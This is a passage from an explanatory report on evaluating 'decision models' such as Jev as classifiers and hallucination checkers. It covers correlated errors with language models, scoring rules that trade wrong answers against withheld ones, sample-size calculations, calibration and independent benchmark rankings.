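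Escalation gained so little because the two models tended to get the same claims wrong. Jev was wrong on 100 of the 495 claims and Astra on 107. If their errors had been independent, both would have been wrong on about 22 claims (100 × 107/495), but both were wrong on 66. Astra could therefore correct only 34 of Jev's errors. It was also wrong on 41 claims that Jev had got right, so replacing all of Jev's verdicts with Astra's would have added seven errors.

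Shared errors also weaken a stricter rule that passes a claim only if both models accept it. If the models' errors were independent, about 3% of unsupported claims would pass (0.232 × 0.141). In Do Rosario and Atef's data, both models accepted 24 of the 198 unsupported claims, or 12%, only slightly fewer than the 14% that Astra accepted when used alone. The rule would also reject 31% of the sound claims.

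*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* found even stronger agreement on errors when models scored essays, chatbot replies and other texts against written criteria. The researchers took Jev's 84 most confident errors on criteria with graded levels and had three language models judge the same cases. Of the 252 verdicts, 96.0% repeated Jev's wrong answer. If the errors had been independent, about 50% would have done so, based on how often the language models gave the same wrong answer in comparable cases.

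Escalation never sends confident errors to the second judge, and these figures suggest that the second judge would seldom correct them. Even with thresholds chosen on the test data, starting with Jev and escalating to one of these language models beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 percentage points. The evidence somewhat overstates the problem, because human raters had disagreed with each other on 62 of the 72 errors that had several ratings, and in some of those cases the models may have shared a reasonable opinion. More expensive models from the same companies repeated Jev's confident errors about as often as these models did.

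*JEV-as-a-Judge* reached a more favourable result on JudgeBench, where a model must pick the correct one of two answers to hard questions in mathematics, coding, logic and other subjects. Jev made 75 errors on 350 pairs. GPT-6 Astra corrected 60 of them and was wrong on only 9 pairs that Jev had got right. The two models' errors still overlapped about three times as often as they would by chance, but Astra made so few errors that the overlap mattered little.

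Escalation therefore helps when the second judge is much more accurate. This is often true of a language model that can reason before it answers, if the claim requires a calculation. Escalation helps less when the checker only has to compare a claim with a text. On HaluEval, Jev caught 80.1% of the hallucinated answers and accepted 94.4% of the correct ones, while GPT-6 Astra caught 79.6% and accepted 97.1%.

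Combining several checkers has also brought only modest gains. Hobbs and Hinson, who sell their system, combine two decision models with a leading language model. The system scored 79.51% on LLM-AggreFact, compared with 79.45% for the best single decision model. Its most useful result may be that when both decision models confidently accepted a claim, they were right 98.7% of the time, but this settled only a fifth of the claims, and the rest needed the language model.

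### Errors that enter before the check

A checker judges only the claims it receives. If the splitter in the first example misses 5% of the claims and they stay in the text, 5 of the 100 unsupported claims never reach the checker. The checker lets through 20% of the other 95, which is 19, so 24 remain instead of 20. A splitter can also change a claim's meaning, for example by separating "it bounced on Tuesday" from the sentence that identifies the payment.

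Splitting claims into smaller parts makes a checker stricter. In a summary of several sentences, one wrong detail is easy to miss among many right ones. Hobbs and Hinson's system, which splits claims this way, caught 33 of 57 unsupported news summaries, while one of its decision models, reading each summary whole, caught 21. But on claims from Wikipedia, the system accepted only 71% of the supported ones, while the decision model accepted 88%. The system often rejected a fair paraphrase or a claim with one trivial detail missing from the source. Part of the reason is that a claim passes only if all its parts do. If a supported claim has three parts and the checker passes each with an independent probability of 90%, the whole claim passes only 73% of the time.

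The source can be wrong, incomplete or out of date. Even a perfect checker will approve a false claim if the source contains the same falsehood, just as Jev repeated answers from an outdated summary. It will also reject a true claim if the program retrieved the wrong passage. *MuninAI*'s developers left two search tools off an early version of the list they used to collect evidence for their checker, so any passages those tools had found were missing. Long sources are also harder to check against. One of the decision models in Hobbs and Hinson's study had a balanced accuracy of 80.2% with documents of under 200 words and 74.7% with those of 800 words or more.

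The wording of the question also affects the result. *Just Ask Jev* (2026) compared a general question about hallucination with one specifically about faithfulness to the source. On RAGTruth, the specific question raised Jev's score for separating faulty texts from sound ones from 0.79 to 0.88. On LLM-AggreFact, the best specific question made almost no difference. In one conversation, a chatbot mentioned an invented report only to admit that the source didn't contain it, and Jev still gave a probability of 0.61 to 0.78 that the reply was faulty. The question was worded so that the chatbot's earlier use of the report could count as a fault.

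In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Jev gave the same verdict every time the researchers repeated a request, but changed 4 of 48 verdicts when they paraphrased the instructions.

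## What evidence would show a lower error rate?

Suppose the support desk wants to know whether Jev would misroute fewer tickets than the language model it uses now. TypeSafe and a sceptic could both accept the result of a test if they agreed on its rules before anyone saw the answers. They would have to settle what counts as an error, which tickets to use, how many are enough, how to treat withheld answers, and which language models Jev has to beat.

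### What counts as an error

The right answers have to come from outside the systems being compared, such as records of which team solved each problem. If they come from another model, the test measures agreement with that model instead of accuracy. Suppose a reference model is right on 90% of yes-or-no questions and a decision model agrees with it 95% of the time. The decision model's accuracy could be as low as 85%, if the reference model was right in every disagreement, or as high as 95%, if the reference model was wrong in every one.

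The two sides also have to agree on which errors to count. If they count only invented team names, Jev can't make an error by design, so there is no need for a test. For the desk, an error is a ticket that the program sends to the wrong team. An unreadable reply from a language model should also count as an error, unless ordinary code can repair it.

The unit used to count errors matters as much as the definition of an error. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) released version 2 of its Decision Index, which includes 15 questions about each of 1,500 private documents, such as invoices and résumés. A document counts as right only if all 15 answers are right. Drex Max v1.1, a decision model from Nace AI, got 97% of the answers right but only 63% of the documents, as expected if errors are independent ($0.97^{15} = 0.63$). The language model Claude Haiku 5.5, at its highest setting,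 got 99% of the answers and 92% of the documents right. The two models therefore differed by 2 percentage points on answers but by 29 on documents. A company that pays an invoice only if every field is right should measure the error rate per invoice.

### The same cases and the same information

Every system should get the same tickets, team descriptions and worked examples, if any. Developers can adapt the prompt to each system on practice tickets, but must stop before the test begins. Tang and Zheng found at least seven early papers whose researchers chose a design, threshold or measure after seeing results. In one, a series of changes to the input raised the main result, a correlation, from 0.576 to 0.797. Deußer and colleagues avoided this by fixing one template per dataset.

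A single fixed wording may happen to suit one system. Benchmark Heaven's *Jev-class decision models* (2026) describes a small open model that answered 72% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly, but only 21% when the testers listed "no" before "yes". The test should therefore put each question in several forms and report the average and the spread. Artificial Analysis does something similar with 120 questions and 440 variations that reorder the options, swap labels or negate the question.

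The test should include some tickets that have no right answer on the list, like the job application that no team handles. The desk can include more of these than it normally receives, to measure their error rate more precisely, and then weight them by their usual share of the mail when it calculates the overall rate. Suppose they make up 3% of the mail, and a system misroutes half of them but only 2% of ordinary tickets. The overall error rate is 0.97 × 2% + 0.03 × 50%, or 3.4%, and the unanswerable tickets cause nearly half of it. Without them, the measured error rate would have been 2%.

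The wording of the option to decline can also favour one system over another. Artificial Analysis now uses ten phrasings of its "I don't know" option. The desk should have separate options for "another team" and "not enough information", because Jev was much better at rejecting all the listed answers than at indicating that it didn't have enough information.

The tickets should be newer than every model in the test, or at least unpublished, so that no model can have learned the answers in training. Hosted models such as Jev receive every question, so the questions stay private only until someone runs the test. The testers could use the tickets once and then publish them with names removed. If they publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the questions and answers before the test, anyone can later confirm that nobody changed them.

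### The price of a wrong answer

A system that answers everything will usually make more errors than one that withholds its doubtful answers, so the scoring has to say how much worse an error is than no answer. Let $t$ be the confidence that the desk requires before its program acts. A right answer earns 1 point, a withheld answer earns 0, and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points. If an answer has a probability $p$ of being right, its expected score is

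$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

The expected score from answering is positive only if $p$, the system's chance of being right, is greater than $t$, the required confidence. A system therefore does best by answering whenever $p$ is above $t$, and guessing or being too cautious lowers its expected score. The penalty for a wrong answer is 1 point when $t$ is 0.5, 3 points when it is 0.75 and 9 points when it is 0.9.

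The rule matches the desk's costs. In the earlier example, a person's check cost \$1 and a misrouted ticket cost \$20, so the required confidence was 0.95. Compared with having a person check the ticket, a right answer saves \$1 and a wrong one loses \$19. The formula gives the same ratio, 0.95/0.05 = 19.

Suppose system A answers all of 100 tickets and gets 8 wrong. System B answers 80, gets 2 wrong and withholds the rest:

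| Required confidence | Penalty per error | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 84 | 76 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 68 | 72 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 20 | 60 |

B is the better choice if the desk requires a confidence above 0.70, and A is better below that. But the table doesn't show that B would make fewer errors if both systems answered the same share of questions. If six of A's eight errors are among its 20 least confident answers, the desk can withhold those 20 and A will match B. The testers should rank each system's answers by confidence, keep the same share from each and compare the errors that remain.

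A model can give fewer wrong answers overall even as a larger share of the answers it attempts are wrong. The Decision Index includes multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, and adds an option to decline. According to Artificial Analysis' *SubQ Snap 1.3 scores 77 on the Decision Index v2.1* (2026), version 1.3 of Snap, a decision model from Subquadratic, scored higher on these questions than version 1.2. But it attempted only 22% of them, down from 50%, and answered only 2% of all the questions correctly, down from 9%. Wrong answers therefore fell from about 41% of all the questions to about 20%, so by OpenAI's measure the new version hallucinates about half as much. Yet the share of its attempted answers that were wrong rose from 82% to about 91%.

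Giving every system the same threshold doesn't solve the problem, because vendors' scales differ. Google released a decision model of its own, Gemini Decision 1, in November. AI Founders' *Google Copied Jev's Decision API Down to the Word* (2026) reports that it gives a correct "yes" a probability of about 0.92, where Jev and OpenAI's model give a flat 1.0. A threshold of 0.95 would withhold all such answers from Google's model and none from the other two, even if all three were equally accurate. (Jev 1.13 never went above 0.99 in Li and colleagues' yes-or-no tests, so TypeSafe may have changed the scale in version 1.14.)

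Artificial Analysis avoids choosing a threshold by averaging over all of them. Multiplying the points above by $1-t$ gives $1-t$ for a right answer and $-t$ for a wrong one, with the same ratio between them. Let $c$ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A program that acts whenever the stated probability $p$ exceeds $t$ then earns, on average over all thresholds from 0 to 1,

$$\int_0^p (c - t)\,dt = cp - \frac{p^2}{2}$$

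Rescaled to run from 0 to 100, this becomes the company's Decision Score:

$$50\,\bigl(1 + c - (p-c)^2\bigr)$$

A right answer given a probability of 0.97 scores almost 100, and a wrong one scores 3. A wrong answer at 0.55 scores 35. A model that puts all its probability on "I don't know" scores 50, so Snap gained by declining questions it would otherwise have got wrong with some confidence.

The average suits a public ranking because its readers have different needs. But half of the thresholds it covers are below 0.5, and few companies would act on an answer that is more likely wrong than right. A desk that requires a probability of 0.95 should calculate the score at that threshold.

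### How many tickets are enough

The number of tickets depends mainly on how small a difference the desk wants to detect. Suppose one system misroutes a share $p_1$ of tickets and another misroutes $p_2$. With separate tickets for each system, a standard approximation for the number needed per system is

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\bigl[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\bigr]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

The 1.96 limits the risk of finding a difference when there is none to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (its power). Distinguishing an error rate of 3% from one of 2% takes 7.85 × (0.0291 + 0.0196)/0.0001, or about 3,800 tickets per system. Distinguishing 30% from 20% takes about 290 per system. A small test can therefore show that a model is bad at something, but it can't reliably rank two models with low error rates.

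The desk can use fewer tickets if it gives both systems the same ones, because only tickets on which exactly one system is wrong help show which has the lower error rate. Suppose the error rates are 3% and 2%, and both systems are wrong on 1.5% of tickets. Then one is wrong alone on 1.5% and the other on 0.5%, and about 1,600 tickets are enough. If their errors were independent, the desk would still need about 3,800. Jev and language models often make the same errors, so the reduction can be large.

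Jev would answer 3,800 questions for about 15 cents, at the \$0.040 per thousand decisions that Benchmark Heaven measured. Labeling those questions with the right answers would cost \$3,800, at \$1 a ticket.

A perfect score is also weaker evidence than it seems. If a system has a true error rate of $p$, the probability of no errors in $n$ cases is $(1-p)^n$. For 300 cases and an error rate of 1%, this is about 5%, so a system that makes no errors in 300 cases could still have an error rate of nearly 1%. Tang and Zheng list several such results. In one study, Jev passed all 63 of its contract checks, so its error rate could be as high as 4.6%. In another, it gave 100 right answers out of 100, but these were answers to 20 questions asked five times each. If repeating a question adds almost no information, the true error rate could be as high as 14%.

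Calibration measurements should also account for chance. *TypedBench* compares each model's ECE with the value that chance alone would produce on the same number of cases.

### What Jev has to beat

Most early studies compared Jev with language models that had to write their answers. Of the 26 papers that Tang and Zheng could classify, only five included a comparison in which the probabilities of the answer options were read directly from an ordinary language model. TypeSafe's comparison tool also asks language models to write out their probabilities. Comparisons with written answers can't show whether any advantage for Jev comes from making better choices or from reading probabilities directly instead of asking for them in text.

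The test therefore needs a language model with an option readout. The testers should correct its probabilities and Jev's with the same method and the same labelled practice tickets, and report the results before and after, because the correction can change the ranking. Tang and Zheng cite a study of social science tasks in which Jev was better calibrated than most language models, but fitting a single temperature was enough for some cheap ones to overtake it.

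The test also needs to include a language model that can reason before it answers, since the desk could buy one. On version 2 of the Decision Index, Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 77 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna 76, both at their highest settings, while the best decision model scored 73. GPT-6 Luna cost 15 times as much as that model and took 11 seconds per task instead of 0.3. That delay is fine for a desk that answers tickets within an hour but too long for a program that screens card payments. The testers should report time and cost next to the error rate, so each user can decide whether a lower rate justifies the extra time and money.

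*To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) tested decision models as judges of AI-written answers. Without a reference answer, the best decision model scored 79.3%, about the same as GPT-5.6 without reasoning and 8.4 points below GPT-5.6 with reasoning. When GPT-5.6 first wrote a reference answer, every decision model scored between 87.2% and 92.8%, about as well as GPT-5.6 with reasoning. Judging 16 answers to one question cost half a cent with GPT-5.6 and Jev together, compared with eight cents with GPT-5.6 alone. These results are stronger evidence that decision models work well as part of a larger system than that they can replace language models, because they did best when GPT-5.6 had already worked out the answer.

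For the same reason, the test has to cover the whole task, including the parts that Jev can't do. Suppose Jev lowers routing errors from 3% to 2%, but a language model still writes the replies, and 5% of them contain an unsupported statement. If the two kinds of error are independent, the share of tickets with at least one error falls from 7.9% to 6.9%, a reduction of only 12%, even though routing errors fall by a third.

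The comparison should also keep the rest of the program the same. Tang and Zheng describe a study of a mobile network in which Jev completed 43% of tasks in the original program. It completed 96% after the researchers stored earlier interpretations for reuse and let an ordinary scheduling program decide where to run each job. The gap between Jev and the language models was only 3.5 to 8.4 points. A company that changed its program when it switched to Jev could easily credit Jev with an improvement that came from the program.

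### What would credit the architecture

Even if Jev had a lower error rate in such a test, the reason could be its training data, size or reward. Researchers can separate these effects only by changing one factor at a time.

Two studies that Tang and Zheng review come close to isolating the effect of the output stage. Yu and Yao trained an open image model with either a dedicated output stage for decisions or the usual one that scores tokens, keeping the network, data and amount of training the same. Average accuracy was 0.761 with both. Ren and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to tell scam calls from ordinary ones. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.972 as a decision model and 0.950 when they trained it to write answers and used its token probabilities. After temperature scaling, both versions had the same calibration error (ECE), 0.050. A new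 output stage seems to make little difference to accuracy, but this evidence comes from only two studies.

*System One models Are Not Better Rerankers* (Dinzinger, Ghosh Dastidar and Granitzer, 2026) tests the effect of training models to make decisions. The task is reranking, in which a model reorders 100 passages from a keyword search to put those that answer the query first. For each of six Qwen models with 0.6 to 27 billion parameters, the paper compares the original language model with versions that developers had trained to make decisions and versions trained to rerank. Scores run from 0 to 100 and depend on the ten passages the model ranks highest.

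For models of up to 9 billion parameters, decision training changed the original model's score by between −2.5 and +0.7 points, so it gave almost no improvement. Training for reranking added 6 to 30 points. At 27 billion parameters, both kinds of training gave scores of about 60, compared with 56 for the original model. Decision models with at least 4 billion parameters were better calibrated than the published rerankers when the question was whether the passage answers the query, but not when the researchers used a slightly looser question.

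The comparison uses the same underlying network but different training data. The rerankers were trained on search queries and the decision models on other material. The comparison also can't show what RLCD would do, because the decision models in the study only imitate Jev's kind of output.

*To Jev or Not to Jev* makes a similar comparison using Kev-4B, an open decision model whose base model is also available. It attributes most of Kev-4B's lower accuracy to the lack of reasoning. Another small decision model, built on a base model from the same family but trained differently, made up part of the difference without reasoning. This suggests that training affects accuracy even when the output format stays the same.

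For Jev, only TypeSafe can run the decisive experiment. It could train Jev's network and an ordinary transformer of the same size on the same data, each once with RLCD and once with ordinary supervised learning. If Jev's network made fewer errors under both kinds of training, the improvement would come from the architecture, but if errors fell only with RLCD, it would come from the training. An outside auditor could test the four models without seeing how they work, so TypeSafe wouldn't have to reveal the design. Training each model several times would show how much of any difference was due to chance.

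### TypeSafe's own results

TypeSafe's launch evaluations judged Jev against the answers of two other models, which paddo (2026), in *The Thirty-Cent Judge*, identifies as GPT-6 and Claude Fable 5.1. High agreement with two strong models makes it likely that Jev is reasonably accurate, but it can't show that Jev makes fewer errors than they do. TypeSafe also published no calibration curve (paddo, 2026).

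paddo, a programmer, then used Jev to sort 9,081 doubtful product matches that were waiting for human review. It took 13 minutes and cost 32 cents, and about a fifth of the matches were good enough to publish. Jev disagreed with a human reviewer once, and paddo concluded that Jev was right. This is evidence that Jev is cheap and useful, but one disagreement isn't enough to estimate an error rate.

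The trial at Jack & Jill, the recruitment company, is better evidence because the data were private and hiring managers supplied the right answers. By AI Engineer's figures, the two models' shortlists missed 5.4% and 6.1% of the candidates that managers wanted to meet, but the trial was too small to tell whether this difference was due to chance. By the formula above, reliably detecting a difference this small would take about 17,000 such candidates per model, or over 110 for each of the 150 jobs. Testing both models on the same candidates, as the company did, reduces that number by an unknown amount.

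The trial supports the claim that Jev did about as well as Gemini for less money, and TypeSafe doesn't claim more. The comparison model was cheap, and TypeSafe published the results itself. The measure covers only one kind of error. It doesn't count how many unsuitable candidates each model shortlisted, or how many good ones no manager considered.

### What the independent rankings measure

Jevals appeared within three days of Jev's launch, and its website carries the branding of JobYap, a job-search site. Li and colleagues list its data as openly licensed, so anyone can check the results, but developers can also train on the published questions. Jevals' comparison of speed and cost dates from September, before version 1.14.

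JevBench is the work of Benchmark Heaven, a site that ranks AI models. *Bongard* credits it to Standhartinger and contributors. Version 1.2, from 20 September, put 534 decisions to each system, and the site published its code, scoring rules and some of the questions. Jev came first overall. The overall score is the geometric mean of four parts (the fourth root of their product), so speed and cost make up half of it:

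| System | Accuracy | Calibration | Speed | Cost | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.13 | 90 | 83 | 83 | 52 | 75.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 97 | 90 | 78 | 28 | 66.2 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 96 | 97 | 72 | 17 | 57.8 |
| classifier.dev (unranked) | 90 | 78 | 88 | 84 | 84.8 |

The language models GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash both beat Jev on accuracy and calibration. If only those two parts counted, DeepSeek would score about 96, Luna 93 and Jev 86. The service in the last row, classifier.dev, runs Jev but scored nine points higher overall than Jev itself, mainly because its subscription makes each decision cheaper.

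The accuracy figure is an average over four groups of questions. Jev got all the easy ones right and 74.1% of the 220 hard ones, with a margin of error of about six points. The test is large enough that Luna's lead in accuracy is unlikely to be luck, but far too small to distinguish a 3% error rate from a 2% one.

By 5 October, Jev had fallen to third place on JevBench, according to PyTorchKR's *Jev와 유사한 오픈소스 결정 모델에 대한 정리* (2026), a Korean survey of open models similar to Jev. Jev scored 72.1 points, behind the open models Cygnet (73.7) and Winnow-12B (73.2). These scores still combined accuracy with speed and cost, so the fall doesn't mean Jev had become less accurate.

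The Jev Decision Index is separate from Artificial Analysis' similarly named index. An engineer at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open models, runs it unofficially and has published its scoring code. PyTorchKR reports that in early October the index scored 70 models on 38 benchmarks, and that Jev got 57.9 points, ahead of every open model. Gemma 4 31B, with a new way of reading its answers and no extra training, placed third with 57.3.

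Two weeks later the index ranked 174 models, and Jev 1.14 was 13th with 61.5 points. The Stochastic Parrot's *Jev Decision Index* (2026), an audit that an AI system wrote for a largely automated news site, found that public benchmarks now made up only 20% of the full score, private tests of the same skills 50%, and private tasks from new fields 30%. Only the index's maintainers can run the private tests, so outsiders can't check the questions, although they can check the arithmetic.

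Jev 1.14 ranked 13th on the full score but would have ranked 20th on the public benchmarks alone. This is mild evidence that it didn't benefit more than its competitors from memorizing public questions. But including the private tests moved the typical model six places up or down, so a rise of seven isn't unusual.

The Artificial Analysis index meets more of the criteria than the others. Private datasets make up 45% of it, several tests let the model decline, the document test counts whole documents, and the index includes language models that can reason. According to Artificial Analysis, version 2.1 also reports accuracy and a "non-hallucination rate" separately for its two tests of knowledge and reasoning. A further 15% of the index is the company's own implementation of a TypeSafe benchmark about workplace documents, so a task chosen by the vendor is tested independently. Jev 1.14 was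 the third-fastest decision model on version 2 but was not among the top three by score.

The ranking is also changing quickly. In December, Snap 1.3 scored 77 on version 2.1, the same score that Claude Haiku 5.5 had reached on version 2 a month earlier. The two versions differ slightly, so the matching scores don't establish that decision models have caught up. Part of Snap's gain also came from declining more of the hard questions.

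The strongest recent result in Jev's favour is for images. *OmniDecisionBench* (2026) tested decision models on more than 100,000 questions about pictures, charts and scanned text. Jev 1.14 was right 80.1% of the time on average over 42 datasets, several points ahead of two general language models that accept images. The decision models also had low calibration error on most kinds of task. The sample is easily large enough to show that Jev beats those two models on these questions, but the results don't show why.
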